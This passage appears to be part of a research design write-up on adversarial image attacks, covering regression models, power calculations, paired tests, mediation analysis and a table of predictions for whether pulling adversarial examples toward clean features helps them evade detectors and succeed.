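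where $u_i$ reflects how easy the image is, $v_m$ how vulnerable the model is, and $\beta_\lambda$ the effect of the closeness term. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used a regression of this type on medical cases that the researchers ran 20 times each. It compared the model with and without the effect of interest, a test that still works reasonably well when success rates approach 0% or 100%. The closeness effect may also differ between networks, so the researchers should fit it separately for each one as well.

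Treating several runs on the same image as independent makes the standard error too small, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using paired differences, with standard errors that account for groups of related items. With seven levels, four detectors and several networks, some differences will look significant by chance. The researchers should therefore name one main test for each hypothesis in advance and correct the rest for multiple comparisons, for example with Holm's method, which *evalci* includes.

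How many images would this take? To tell success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart with 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real), two separate groups of images each need about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For 80% and 85%, this gives about 900 images per group. With 200 per group, the number of images in Borji's transfer tests, the power would be only about 26%. A paired test can also be underpowered. In a worked example in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), 500 test items gave about 25% power and 2,000 gave nearly 80%.

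Pairing usually makes the required sample much smaller, though. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of language models and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired test. If the attack succeeds on 9% of images only with the pull and on 4% only without it, as in the McNemar example, about 410 images are enough. Comparing detection rates takes more images, because only those that the attack flips can contribute.

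### Does the effect run through closeness?

If the pull lowers the detection rate, it might do so by bringing the features closer to clean data or through a side effect, such as making the perturbation smoother. Mediation analysis tries to divide the effect between these two routes. For example, the pull might lower detection by 30 points and shorten the distance by 2 units. If detection is 10 points lower for each unit of distance lost among runs at the same level of $\lambda$, then 20 of the 30 points come from the shorter distance and 10 from something else.

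This calculation assumes that nothing else affects both distance and detection once $\lambda$ is fixed. The experiment doesn't guarantee that, because the researchers set $\lambda$ but not each example's distance. An easy image may have both a small distance and a low chance of detection. Repeating the attack on each image from different random starts, and comparing only runs on the same image, would deal with this problem. But repeated runs wouldn't help if the pull also changes the network's confidence, which could affect both distance and detection. The arithmetic also assumes that the effects add up, which is only roughly true for rates near 0% or 100%. The placebo pull is more convincing because it requires fewer assumptions.

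### Reading the results

Each of the rival explanations for closeness predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Outcome that would support it |
|---|---|
| The attack was weak or failed | Smaller budgets bring examples closer to their originals and lower both success and detection, but at a fixed budget the pull doesn't raise success |
| The example imitates the predicted class | The pull lowers detection in the penultimate layer without reducing success, while detectors that use other layers or the pixels still work |
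| The input really changed meaning | People agree with the new labels, and the gain in success disappears when those images no longer count |
| The attack uses predictive but fragile features | The pull raises transfer, and the examples also move towards the target class in the unseen networks, but people still see the original class |
| The attacker optimised for closeness | Detection falls only for detectors that use the same distance, and success doesn't rise |
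| The projection, layer or metric creates it | Examples that look close in a plot aren't close in the full space, or the order of the levels changes with the layer or metric |
| The plot shows only some examples | The difference between levels disappears when the analysis includes every attempt or only images that succeed at both levels |
| Closeness itself makes attacks stealthier and more successful | Success rises and all the detectors catch fewer examples as the pull increases, at every budget, and the placebo has no such effect |

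A null result would be informative only if the pull had shortened the distance and the ordinary attack had left room for improvement. The researchers should also decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, for example those under 3 percentage points. If 13% of 900 paired images change outcome between two levels, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.4 points either way. An interval from −2 to +2.8 would be good evidence that closeness has no important effect on success in that setting. An interval from −6 to +8 would leave the question open, even though neither difference is statistically significant.

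The results can also support one hypothesis but not the other. If detection falls but success does not change, closeness helps hide an attack but does not help it succeed. If success rises only on unseen models, closeness helps with transfer, and the claim should be limited to that.
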